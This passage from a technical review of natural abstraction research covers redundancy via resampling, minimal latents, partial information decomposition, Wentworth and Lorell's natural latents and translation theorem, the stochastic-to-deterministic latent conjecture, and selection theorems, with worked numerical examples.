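Wentworth's main response was to consider infinitely large systems. In one of his examples, somebody measures a stick $N$ times, with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$ each time. The variables are the stick's true length and the $N$ measurements. Redrawing the length given the measurements puts it about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ from their average, and redrawing all the measurements given the new length moves their average by about as much again. After $T$ such rounds the length has wandered by roughly

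$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2T}{N}}$$

With a million measurements and an error of 1 millimetre, this comes to 0.014 millimetres after a hundred rounds and 14 millimetres after a hundred million. The length survives if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of rounds does, but is lost if the order is reversed. Wentworth noticed that the order mattered and left the problem for a mathematician to resolve. Chan and colleagues later remarked that no mathematician had taken it up, and that it wasn't clear in what sense the process converges to an $X^\infty$ at all.

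Statisticians call this procedure *Gibbs sampling* and use it to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. They start from arbitrary values and redraw one variable at a time (in order in the textbook version, at random in Wentworth's) until the values no longer depend on the starting point. This loss of dependence is called *mixing*. Slow mixing is a problem for statisticians because their samples keep reflecting the arbitrary starting point, but Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that persists.

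The comparison is useful because people have a lot of experience with slow mixing. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom on a grid points up or down and tends to agree with its neighbours. At low temperature, a grid that starts out mostly up stays mostly up for a time that grows exponentially with the grid's width. Every arrangement is possible, so the exact definition gives zero, but a large grid would take far too long to reach that limit for anyone to observe it.

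This suggests stopping after a finite number of steps, or counting information as redundant if it leaks away slowly enough. Both options require choosing a number that the 2022 definition doesn't specify. Wentworth and Lorell later avoided this choice in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* by redrawing every variable just once, simultaneously, each given the *original* values of the others. Suppose the variables are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To redraw the first batch, one infers the bias from the other thousand rolls and generates 500 new rolls. The new batches then have almost nothing in common with the old ones except the bias.

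They prove that if a system of at least three variables has any good summary of the kind they want, the redrawn variables are also such a summary, with an error at most a fixed multiple as large. The multiples run as high as nine, which they admit is unaesthetic. They also tested the redrawn variables on 24 noisy measurements of a single number. Predicting the redrawn variables from one measurement alone gave an error of 2.13 bits, and predicting the number itself gave 2.14. The redrawn variables therefore did as well as the number itself, though neither error is small.

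### Redundancy without copies

Surviving resampling is a weaker condition than the gear example suggests. If two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables determine the third. Resampling one variable at a time therefore changes nothing, and the definition counts all 2 bits in the system as redundant. But no variable on its own gives any information about either of the others, so there are no copies in the ordinary sense.

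Chan and colleagues give a more direct example, a system that contains exactly two copies of each variable. All of its information is redundant, whatever the variables are. Such tightly coupled pairs are probably common at small scales in physics, and it's hard to see why a mind would care about them.

The obvious repair is to redraw several variables at once. If we redraw any two of the three coin variables together, the process can reach every allowed state, and all the information is eventually lost. In an infinite system, Wentworth allows redraws of any finite set, so information survives only if it has infinitely many copies. For a finite system, we must also choose how many variables to redraw together. The definition takes the list of variables as given, and a different list for the same system can change which information survives.

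### The link back to distance

Wentworth argued that redundant information includes everything the telephone theorem picks out. The theorem concerns the summary that survives in the limit along a chain of non-overlapping layers, each made up of some of the variables. Each redraw changes a single variable, and so at most one layer. The later layers still hold the summary, so the redraw can't destroy it. This is true of every chain, so the single function $F(X^0)$ contains the summaries for all of them.

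That partly answers Wentworth's 2021 question about compressing the summaries for different directions, though it doesn't limit the size of $F$. The argument is only a sketch. Chan and colleagues find it plausible and restated it, but did not prove it formally. They suggested doing so by showing that $F$ doesn't change under resampling and that every other function with this property can be computed from $F$.

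Wentworth also argued that variables far apart in the system are independent given $F$. This second claim is more important for the theory but less well supported. In the gear, someone who knows the overall rotation would learn nothing about the rattling on one side from the rattling on the other. If this claim holds, $F$ contains all the information that distant parts share. But the argument assumes that $X^\infty$, given $X^0$, has the same local network of dependencies as the original system. The proof of that assumption failed, and Wentworth came to think the assumption was probably false.

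A weak point in the sketch is its use of the Hammersley-Clifford theorem to get from local dependencies to a network. The theorem in its usual form requires every state to be possible, but when every state of a finite system is possible, resampling conserves nothing.

### Minimal latents

In December 2022, Wentworth approached the problem from the side of the mind that does the abstracting. He started with how children learn words. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible images, and a rule that decides for each one whether it shows an apple takes $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ bits to specify by brute force. Toddlers need only one to three examples, so they must have done nearly all the narrowing down beforehand, and they must have ended up with roughly the same concept as their parents. (One reader replied that most of this could be the work of the learner's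 built-in biases. In that case, the agreement between toddlers and parents might have more to do with their brains than with apples.)

Wentworth models the concept as a latent variable $\Lambda$ that accounts for what the observations have in common, so that given $\Lambda$ they are independent:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)$$

If the observations are trees, $\Lambda$ might be the general facts about trees. A complete list of every detail of every tree would also make the observations independent, since nothing is left to be correlated once the list is known. To exclude such latents, Wentworth asks for a *minimal latent* $\Lambda^*$. It makes the observations independent, and any other latent that does so contains all the information that $\Lambda^*$ has about them. In symbols, $\Lambda^* \to \Lambda \to X$ is a Markov chain for every qualifying $\Lambda$. Two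 minds that both look for the smallest such latent could then arrive at the same one.

The connection with redundancy comes from treating the trees themselves as latents. With only two trees, the first qualifies as a latent, because once we know everything about it, it can't be correlated with anything. All the information in the minimal latent $\Lambda^*$ about the trees must therefore be present in the first tree, and likewise in the second. With $n$ trees, any $n-1$ of them qualify, since only one is left to vary. Those $n-1$ trees then contain all the information in $\Lambda^*$ about the trees, so redrawing the remaining one can't change it. $\Lambda^*$ therefore survives resampling, which makes it a function of the redundant information. Chan and colleagues call this argument informal too.

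A minimal latent exists only when conditioning on the redundant information makes the variables independent. The two bits that agree 99% of the time don't meet this condition. They have no redundant information in the exact sense, so a minimal latent would have to be empty, and conditioning on an empty latent leaves them correlated.

Wentworth and Lorell later explained the general reason. Suppose that $\Lambda^*$ takes all its information about the variables from $X_1$, and could equally well take it from $X_2$. Then

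$$P(\Lambda^*\mid X_1 = x_1) = P(\Lambda^*\mid X_2 = x_2)$$

for every pair of values $x_1, x_2$ that can occur together. If all pairs can occur together, both sides must be the same constant, and $\Lambda^*$ gives no information about anything. Their illustration is a gas at equilibrium. If one small region indicates a temperature of 10°C, the probability that another region indicates 20°C has to be practically zero, or temperature couldn't be something that both regions reveal.

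A thousand rolls of a biased die have the same problem. Every sequence of results is possible, so there is no exact minimal latent, although the bias is the obvious candidate. The bias qualifies only with infinitely many rolls, because the long-run frequencies then determine it even if any single roll is discarded.

Wentworth responded by weakening the independence condition for infinite systems. The new condition requires only that, given $\Lambda$, any finite set of variables is nearly independent of all but finitely many of the others. This also suits ordinary concepts better, since two oaks have more in common than two trees chosen at random, and the general concept of a tree shouldn't have to explain everything they share. He argued that such latents exist when each variable interacts directly with a limited number of neighbours, but his argument relied on the claim that distant variables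 are independent given the redundant information, whose proof had failed. He had only a hunch that such latents exist in other systems.

He counted the agreement between the definitions based on distance, redundancy and minimal latents as one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence. The definitions do broadly agree, but the sketches mainly show that redundant information contains what the other two pick out. The example of the coins that record whether they match shows how much else it can contain.

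### Partial information decomposition

Information theorists have also long tried to define redundancy. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced, divides the information that several sources give about a target into a part that the sources share, parts that only one of them has, and *synergy*, which is available only when the sources are combined. If the sources are the two coins and the target is whether they match, all the information is synergy, because the coins together determine the target but neither reveals anything about it alone. Resampling treats the same three variables as completely redundant, so the two approaches define redundancy differently.

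*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) explains that Williams and Beer modelled their axioms on the intersection of sets. They proposed a measure that satisfied these axioms. But when the target is the pair of results from two independent coins, each coin gives 1 bit about the pair, and the measure counts this as 1 bit of shared information. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) recounts the objection by Harder and colleagues that the measure confuses having the same amount of information with having the same information. The natural remedy is a further axiom, *independent identity*, under which independent sources share no information about the pair they form.

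With three sources, this axiom can make the parts add up to more than the whole. For example, the sources could be the two coins and the record of whether they match, with all three together as the target. Any two of the sources are independent and determine the whole target, so by the new axiom no two of them share anything. Each source alone gives 1 bit about the target, so without overlap they add up to 3 bits, but the target contains only 2. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) states that any measure that obeys independent identity and the usual axioms must fail to make the parts add up to the whole when there are three sources.

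Two sources are enough for another conflict. Suppose a lamp lights only if two independent switches are both on. Seeing either switch off shows that the lamp is off, so the switches seem to share information about the lamp. But it also seems reasonable to require that they share no more information about the lamp than about the full state of both switches, since that state determines the lamp. Under *independent identity*, the switches share no information about their full state, so they can share none about the lamp. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) proves this for every function of independent sources, provided that redundancy is never negative.

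At least one axiom must therefore be dropped, and the choice depends on what the redundancy measure is used for. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* mentions a measure, based on what several agents know in common, that violates independent identity but still has a clear interpretation.

Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he didn't find this literature useful for his purposes because it deals with small systems, where he doubted that any definition could have all the desired properties. He hoped that one could in systems with very many variables. The counterexamples are small systems, but a large system can contain them, so his hope depends on them making up only a negligible part of it.

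Wentworth became interested in redundancy about a target $Y$, and Chan and colleagues describe an unpublished result of his. The procedure starts with $n$ variables and removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about $Y$. The total loss can't exceed $H(Y)$. If $Y$ has 10 bits of entropy and there are a thousand variables, then at some step the largest possible loss is at most 0.01 bits, so removing any single remaining variable loses almost nothing. Wentworth conjectured that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. Unlike his earlier results, this one works for finite systems and includes an explicit error. However, the plateau may come after all the information about $Y$ has been lost.

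### Information that is almost redundant

For the two bits that agree 99% of the time, one mind could use the first bit as its latent and another could use the second. Both latents make the bits independent, but neither is minimal, because neither contains all the information in the other. Yet each determines the other to within 0.08 bits, so for most purposes the two minds have the same concept, which the exact definitions miss.

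The theory needs conditions that can hold approximately, and a guarantee that small errors in them cause only small differences between the latents. Resampling and minimal latents provided neither. When Wentworth and Lorell presented natural latents in December 2023, they described the handling of approximation as "a major piece missing previously".

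## Natural latents and guaranteed translation between models

In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that tolerate small errors. They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, whose models assign the same probabilities to two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latents to explain them. They work out which latents guarantee Alice that Bob's latent contains all the information in hers, whichever latent he uses.

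### Mediators and redunds

The paper requires both observers to have a latent that fully explains why $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. Such a latent is a *mediator*: for anyone who knows its value, the observables are independent. In the approximate version, they may still share a few bits:

$$I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med}$$

The other condition is redundancy. A latent is a *redund* if someone could work out its value from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone, with little uncertainty left over:

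$$H(\Lambda|X_1) \le \epsilon_{red}, \qquad H(\Lambda|X_2) \le \epsilon_{red}$$

The paper's example of a redund is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can tell from any small patch of the bicycle. A *natural latent* is both a mediator and a redund. Temperature is roughly a natural latent for two distant regions of a gas.

The hidden switch that controls two lights is an exact natural latent because either light reveals the switch's position, and someone who knows the position learns nothing more about one light from the other. For the two bits that agree 99% of the time, the first bit is a natural latent with an error of 0.08 bits, which is the uncertainty about the first bit that remains after seeing the second.

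Redundancy in this sense is a stricter condition than surviving resampling. The two coins and the record of whether they match survive resampling completely, but the only redund over the three is a constant, which carries no information.

### Any mediator determines any redund

According to the paper's main theorem, if $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is a redund over the same observables, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, with an error of at most

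$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

Intuitively, $X_1$ and $X_2$ both contain the value of $\Lambda'$, so that value is part of the information they share, and $\Lambda$ accounts for all of that information.

To prove the bound, split the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into a part that $X_1$ would remove and a part that would remain:

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|\Lambda,X_1)$$

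The last term is at most $\epsilon_{red}$, because $X_1$ alone nearly fixes $\Lambda'$ and knowing $\Lambda$ as well can't add uncertainty. For the other term, note that $X_1$ shares at least as much with the pair $(\Lambda', X_2)$ as with $\Lambda'$ by itself:

$$I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) \le I(X_2;X_1|\Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda,X_2)$$

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most $H(\Lambda'|X_2)$, because the information gained about $\Lambda'$ can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about it once $X_2$ is known. $H(\Lambda'|X_2)$ is again at most $\epsilon_{red}$. Adding everything up gives the bound.

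Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. Each diagram has arrows between variables and an error in bits, and the paper gives rules for combining diagrams. One rule lets them build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from any of several valid diagrams, as long as a single ordering of the variables fits them all. The new diagram's error is at most the sum of their errors. If $X$ nearly determines $Y$, another rule lets them attach a copy of $Y$ to $X$ in any diagram, which adds at most $H(Y|X)$ bits of error. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative, algebraic proof using information theory.

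A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so by the theorem every mediator determines it and it determines every redund. This makes it the smallest mediator and the largest redund. Two natural latents therefore determine each other. In the exact case they are the same variable with different labels, and in the approximate case knowing one leaves only a bounded number of bits about the other unknown.

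This improves on the 2022 definition of minimal latents, which required every other mediator to contain them. Minimality now follows from two conditions that Alice can check within her own model, and small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the conclusion.

### The translation theorem

Suppose that Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ is natural. The paper assumes that Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$, whatever it is, mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so $\Lambda^B$ approximately determines $\Lambda^A$. If $\Lambda^B$ mediates exactly, at most $2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$ remain once $\Lambda^B$ is known. Otherwise, the mediation error of $\Lambda^B$ is added to this bound.

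Conversely, only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because it is always a mediator. Once $X_1$ is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with $X_2$. Alice's guarantee must cover every latent Bob could choose, including this one, so $X_1$ must determine $\Lambda^A$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine $\Lambda^A$ too. Alice's latent is therefore a redund. The paper assumes from the start that it is also a mediator, so it is natural.

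In the example of the two lights, the observer who thinks the second light copies the first has no switch in their model. But their model does include the state of the first light, which is on exactly when the other observer thinks the switch is on, so the switch translates to that state. However, the theorem covers only what the observers expect to see if they leave the lights alone.

The first half of the proof uses only Alice's redundancy condition and Bob's mediation condition, so a redund translates into Bob's model even if it mediates nothing. Alice's mediation condition matters because it makes her latent complete. Without it, she could satisfy the guarantee with a constant, which translates perfectly into every model but is useless.

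The converse also depends on allowing Bob to have strange concepts. For example, an observer whose "concept" of a photograph's left half is every pixel in it has not abstracted anything. If Alice knew that Bob was sensible or had a limited memory, she might be able to rely on a latent that isn't natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this when they say that natural latents are the only ones with the guarantee "absent further constraints".

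The same strange Bob shows how little the guarantee constrains the form of his concepts. If the left half of the photograph is enough to tell the bicycle's colour, then his latent determines the colour, but only in the way a raw image file does, and somebody would still have to find the function that extracts it. The theorem proves that such a function exists but does not limit how complicated it can be. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem in language, where speakers still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

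### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$ and the observables are independent given that common value. The first condition is the deterministic constraint from the telephone theorem, and the independence condition is additional.

Suppose, for example, that a box contains two dice numbered 1 to 6 half the time and two dice numbered 7 to 12 the other half. Alice rolls one die and Bob rolls the other. Alice and Bob can each tell from their own roll which pair was in the box, and given the pair, the rolls are independent. In a table of all 144 combinations of results, the possible ones form two separate blocks of 36, and the natural latent is the label of the block. Every exact natural latent has this structure, though there may be more blocks.

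If the box occasionally contains a mixed pair, the blocks are no longer separate and the exact latent no longer exists. An approximate one still exists as long as mixed pairs are rare. Wentworth and Lorell note that interesting natural latents are usually approximate in practice.

A system can also change quickly in some respects and hardly at all in others, like the earlier pair of bits, one copied perfectly and one flipped with probability 0.1 at each step. Let $X_1$ be the state at the start and $X_2$ the state ten steps later. The first bit is a redund with no error, since both states contain it. Given the first bit, the two states share only 0.008 bits of information, which come from the second bit. The first bit is therefore a natural latent to within 0.008 bits, whereas after a single step the error would have been 0.53 bits. So a system can have a natural latent over long intervals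 but not over short ones.

### Carol's coin

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. The two batches of flips are $X_1$ and $X_2$.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch determines its own median, which can usually be inferred from the second batch too, because both batches tend to have the same majority outcome. The majorities differ mainly when the bias is very close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. With $\epsilon_{med} = 0$ and $\epsilon_{red} = 0.058$, the theorem implies that the bias determines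 the median to within about 0.12 bits.

The bound is valid but loose. Counting the two redundancy errors separately, which the paper leaves as an exercise, halves it to 0.058 bits, because only one of the errors is above zero here. Someone who knows the bias actually has about 0.041 bits of uncertainty about the median. The two medians disagree in a little under 2% of runs.

So the median is a good redund, but it is far from being a mediator. The number of heads in the first batch is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, so specifying it takes 9.97 bits, but only 6.09 for someone who has seen the second batch. The batches therefore share about 3.9 bits. The median accounts for 0.94 of these, which leaves about 2.9 bits of shared information after the median is known. If the first batch has 600 heads, the second will probably have about 600 too, but the median would be the same for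 a coin that gives 900.

The bias, by contrast, mediates perfectly, but no batch of flips determines its exact value, which has infinitely many digits, so $H(\Lambda|X_1)$ is infinite. A more lenient test would count only the information about the bias that the second batch adds to the first. This is about half a bit, and longer batches don't reduce it. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so doubling the flips always narrows it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and $\log_2\sqrt{2} = 0.5$.

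Carol could compromise by rounding the first batch's share of heads down to a whole tenth. The table compares this latent with some others.

| Latent | Bits the batches still share, given the latent | Bits of the latent still unknown after the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| Median of the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| First batch's share of heads, in tenths | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| First batch's number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |
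| Bias | 0 | infinite (0.5 on the lenient test) |

None of these is a natural latent to within a tenth of a bit. Finer rounding accounts for more of the information the batches share, but it makes the rounded value harder to recover from the second batch.

Whether the bias or its rounded version counts as "approximately" natural depends on whether the error is measured in absolute bits or as a fraction of the information the batches share. With a million flips in each batch, the batches share about 8.9 bits, so the half-bit error falls from 13% of the shared information to 6%, and this fraction keeps shrinking as the batches grow. However, the theorem's guarantee is in absolute bits, and the bias's error in bits does not shrink.

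Two distinct concepts can also differ by only half a bit or a bit. Suppose Alice rounds the share of heads to tenths, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, while Bob puts his boundaries at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. The two latents are about equally good, but all of Bob's intervals except those at the ends straddle two of Alice's, so his value leaves about 0.9 bits of uncertainty about hers. The theorem permits this because the errors that go into the bound are just as large. Approximate natural latents therefore give little support to Chan and colleagues' claim 1b, that natural abstractions form a discrete set, unless the errors are small compared with the differences between rival concepts.

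The paper's other standard example, a die of unknown bias, has a similar weakness. Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias as approximately redundant because any 999 of a thousand rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. But their definition requires each observable alone to determine the latent, and a single roll gives very little information about the bias. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the second 500 as the other, which fixes this problem and gives much better error bounds. Even then, the second batch adds about 2.5 bits of information about the bias beyond what the first provides, half a bit for each of the five probabilities that can vary independently in a six-sided die.

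Entropy is also a limited measure of agreement because it doesn't reflect how much each mistake matters. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that when it calls one variable approximately determined by another, it means only that the conditional entropy is close to zero. This does guarantee that the best guess is usually right, since the chance of error is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. But two people could agree on a concept to within 0.01 bits and differ only in rare cases, which might be the ones that matter most.

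### Do stochastic latents imply deterministic ones?

The lenient test for Carol's bias comes from an older definition. When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents in 2023, they used what they now call *stochastic* natural latents, which replace the redundancy condition by a weaker one:

$$I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Each observable has to provide nearly all the available evidence about the latent, but it doesn't have to determine the latent's value. In a reader's example, the temperature affects whether a bathroom mirror fogs up and whether skin gets goose pimples. Someone who has looked at the mirror may learn nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and still not know what it is.

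Stochastic latents are easy to look for in data, because this only requires finding three variables each of which mediates between the other two. But they can include irrelevant information. If Alice adds an unrelated coin toss to her idea of the hidden switch, the result still qualifies, since neither light provides evidence about the toss. Bob cannot reconstruct the toss from his own latent. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell still used stochastic latents, so they could prove only that Bob's latent would give the right probabilities for Alice's. They also had to assume that the two observers' latents are related only through the environment.

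The stricter, *deterministic* definition, with $H(\Lambda|X_i) \le \epsilon$, dates from July 2024. Wentworth and Lorell recall that they already knew it gave a much cleaner theory, but worried that it would apply to fewer real systems. That worry would disappear if every system with a stochastic natural latent also had a deterministic one with a similar error. This is easy to prove for exact latents. If a stochastic latent exists, the table of possible results must divide into blocks, as it did for the dice, and the block label is a deterministic latent. The claim was only a conjecture for approximate latents.

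In April 2025 they offered 500 dollars for a proof. One reader, commenting under *$500 Bounty Problem*, described the task as finding a standard procedure that discards a latent's more random bits and keeps the useful ones, while adding a modest amount of error. In the mirror example, the procedure should replace the temperature with either "warm enough to fog" or "not warm enough". Another reader noticed that this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same threshold as the fog.

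Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof on 22 August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, after spending most of four months on it. Nobody had claimed the prize by then. They first resampled the latent using only $X_2$, so that one redundancy condition held exactly, and relied on an earlier result that this would increase the other errors by at most a fixed factor. They then considered latents that could not be improved on one condition without getting worse on another. For these, they used calculus to show that if two values of the latent are both compatible with some value of $X_2$, they must imply the same probabilities for $X_1$, so merging them adds no error. After all such mergers, $X_2$ fixes the latent exactly. The final error was supposed to be at most nine times the original one.

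The authors expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward", and rewrote their paper around deterministic latents within two weeks. The first step of the proof then turned out to be invalid, and they couldn't repair it.

A small example shows why redrawing the latent can fail. Suppose a fire breaks out on one night in a million. An alarm always detects it, but also sounds falsely on ten nights in a million. Let $X_1$ be whether there is a fire, $X_2$ whether the alarm sounds, and let the latent be $X_1$. Its only error is the uncertainty about $X_1$ that remains when $X_2$ is known, which averages 4.8 millionths of a bit. Now redraw the latent from the alarm, so that on nights when it sounds, the latent takes the value "fire" with probability 1/11. On a night without a fire, $X_2$ now gives information about the latent that $X_1$ doesn't.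 This new error averages 15 millionths of a bit, about three times the old one. If fires and false alarms both become rarer in the same proportion, the ratio of the new error to the old grows without limit, reaching ten when fires occur on about one night in $10^{17}$.

Therefore, no fixed factor can cover every case. This example does not refute the conjecture, because $X_1$ is already a deterministic latent with the original small error.

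Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to save the result by comparing the best stochastic latents with three deterministic ones that are always available: a constant, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The constant leaves $I(X_1;X_2)$ bits unexplained, and the other two have redundancy errors of $H(X_1|X_2)$ and $H(X_2|X_1)$. If no stochastic latent could have a total error below some fixed fraction of the smallest of these three quantities, one of these deterministic latents would always be good enough. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports computer tests on a few families of distributions. Such a bound can't hold for every distribution, because the matched dice have a natural latent with no error while the smallest of the three quantities is 1 bit. It might still hold for restricted cases, such as observables with only two possible values.

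Another approach starts from the information that the stochastic latent $\Lambda$ has about both observables together. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes looking for a function $\Lambda'$ of the observables whose entropy equals that amount, and which has as much information about each observable as possible. If $\Lambda'$ matches $\Lambda$ on each observable, then

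$$H(\Lambda'|X_1) = I(X_1,X_2;\Lambda) - I(X_1;\Lambda) = I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1)$$

The expression on the right is the stochastic redundancy error, so the deterministic error is no larger. The mediation error doesn't change. This would prove the conjecture if such a $\Lambda'$ always existed, which is the difficult part.

Wentworth and Lorell also considered changing their measure of error to depend only on predictions about observables, not on an observer's internal latents. They proved a related result about applying two approximations one after the other and tested a further conjecture numerically. A repair was still in progress in January 2026, when *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* appeared.

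The notice at the top of the August 2025 post now announces a new proof, published on 11 August 2026, but doesn't give its error bound. The forum version of the paper still carries an older note that the problem is open. Readers congratulated the authors on the first proof as well, and one saw it as a sign that the programme could make progress on its core ideas, so early approval is weak evidence that a proof in this area is correct. The new proof is only two months old and is better regarded as a serious claim than as an established theorem.

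The result's usefulness will depend on the factor by which it lets the error grow. Carol's bias has a stochastic error of half a bit, so a factor of nine would guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most 4.5 bits, but a constant already achieves 3.9 bits. Rounding to tenths does much better, with errors of 1.0 and 0.44 bits, so the conjecture holds with a factor of about two, at least in this case.

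The main theorem, its corollaries and the translation theorem assume deterministic latents, so they remain valid even if the conjecture is false. But someone who searched a data set and found three variables that each mediate between the other two would only have a stochastic latent. Without the conjecture, they would have no general assurance that the system also has a latent to which the translation theorem applies.

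### What Alice and Bob must already share

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might see in $X_1$ and $X_2$. They needn't agree about anything else, but the assumption is still demanding because it fails whenever one of them knows more. Suppose Bob has examined Carol's coin under a microscope and knows that it lands heads 70% of the time. For him the two batches of flips are already independent, so he needs no latent to explain them, and nothing in his model varies with the bias that Alice is trying to estimate. Their models differ even though neither of them has made a mistake. A capable AI system would often be in Bob's position relative to a person, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that case unless the two can find some observables on which their predictions match.

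The same assumption limits the theorem's use in science. Wentworth and Lorell hope the theorem will help researchers choose concepts that survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. A natural latent carries over to the new theory if the old theory was right about two parts of the world and the new one explains everything that connects them. A scientist can check whether a concept is natural under the old theory, but not whether that theory's predictions will hold up.

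Bob's latent also has to mediate, and everyday concepts rarely do so alone. If the concept "tree" leaves five bits of what two oaks have in common unexplained, the bound on the remaining uncertainty about Alice's concept is at least five bits, which is probably too loose to be useful. Bob can reduce the error by adding latents for species, climate and soil. The theorem then shows that all his latents *together* determine Alice's, but any single one may correspond to nothing in her model.

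Wentworth and Lorell assume that the observers can agree on some way to divide what they see into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they call this assumption crucial. The division affects which latents are natural. If the photograph of the bicycle is cut into patches, every patch reveals the colour but not the shape. But a computer stores the same photograph as three images, one each for red, green and blue light. If these are the observables, each shows the bicycle's outline, but none alone reveals its colour. Observers who divide the picture in these two ways would get different redunds from identical data, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between the two divisions.

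A person and a language model may not even have the same data to divide. The person learned about dogs mostly by seeing, hearing and touching them, while a model trained only on text learned to predict sequences of words. The theorem could still apply to text, since the person also reads. But the person's concept of a dog would then have to be recoverable from each of two separate passages, and the person and the model would have to assign the same probabilities to the same words. Even then, the guarantee would cover only what can be learned about dogs from the passages, which leaves out much of what the person knows from living with a dog.

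## The argument from selection pressure

The translation theorem applies to minds that already use latents of the right kind. A gas has a temperature whether or not any mind tracks it, and the theorems about redundancy don't show that any mind would. The universality hypothesis also needs an argument that evolution, training or competition tends to produce minds that represent the summaries available in the world. Wentworth hopes to provide this argument with *selection theorems*.

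### What a selection theorem is

In *Selection Theorems*, a research programme published in September 2021, Wentworth describes a selection theorem as a result about which kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The pressure might be natural selection acting on organisms, machine-learning training acting on networks, or the need to make a profit acting on trading strategies. The favoured property is part of what he calls the agent's "type signature", meaning its components (such as goals or a world model), what passes between them, and how they correspond to the physical system that implements them. Without describing the selection process itself, a theorem could show that any design lacking the property does worse than some other design, or that the property is common to most good designs, or to "broad" optima, which still work well after small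 changes.

The bacterium *E. coli* is a simple case that such a theorem should explain. It swims towards sugar, although its small size makes its measurements of the concentration very noisy. Wentworth explained in his AXRP interview that molecules on the cell's surface gain phosphate groups when they sense sugar and lose them at a regular rate, and that the number of phosphates drifts back to a baseline if the concentration stays constant. A high number therefore means that the sugar is increasing, and the bacterium keeps swimming. When the number is low, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Natural selection has produced an internal variable that tracks one useful fact about the water. Biologists would like to know when pressure to find food produces such a variable, and how to recognise it in a model with thousands of interacting genes.

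The best-known selection theorems are the *coherence theorems*. Roughly, if nobody can drain money from an agent through a series of trades, the agent behaves as if it had a utility function and maximised its expected value. Wentworth tried to apply this to financial markets, which are very hard to exploit, and found that economists had already proved that even an ideal market need not have a utility function. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. They might now swap the shares one for one or two for one, depending on how the trades in between changed which traders are rich. The coherence theorems assume that preferences don't depend on history. Without that assumption, the market behaves more like a committee whose members each have their own utility function.

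Even where the coherence theorems hold, they describe only behaviour. An agent could calculate expected utilities or look up every answer in an enormous table, and either way act as if it maximised expected utility. The universality hypothesis is about what minds contain, so it needs theorems about internal structure. These theorems also need to cover more than agents. In a review of *Selection Theorems*, the pseudonymous reviewer DragonGod pointed out that a language model trained only to predict text doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent, and proposed studying whatever optimisation produces.

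### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to imply this internal structure. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to (have the same structure as) the system it regulates. If so, every good regulator would contain a model of its world.

Conant and Ashby's set-up has a system in state $S$, a regulator that responds with an action $R$, and an outcome $Z$ that depends on both. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising the entropy $H(Z)$. Suppose that in one state, the regulator sometimes brings about outcome $a$ and sometimes $b$. If $a$ is more common overall, the regulator would do better to bring about $a$ every time in that state. For example, if $a$ occurs 60% of the time and $b$ 40%, the entropy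 is 0.97 bits, and raising $a$ to 70% lowers it to 0.88. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in a given state. Several actions may still lead to that outcome, but switching between them at random would add needless complexity. So in the simplest optimal regulator, the action is a function of the state, and they call this function a model.

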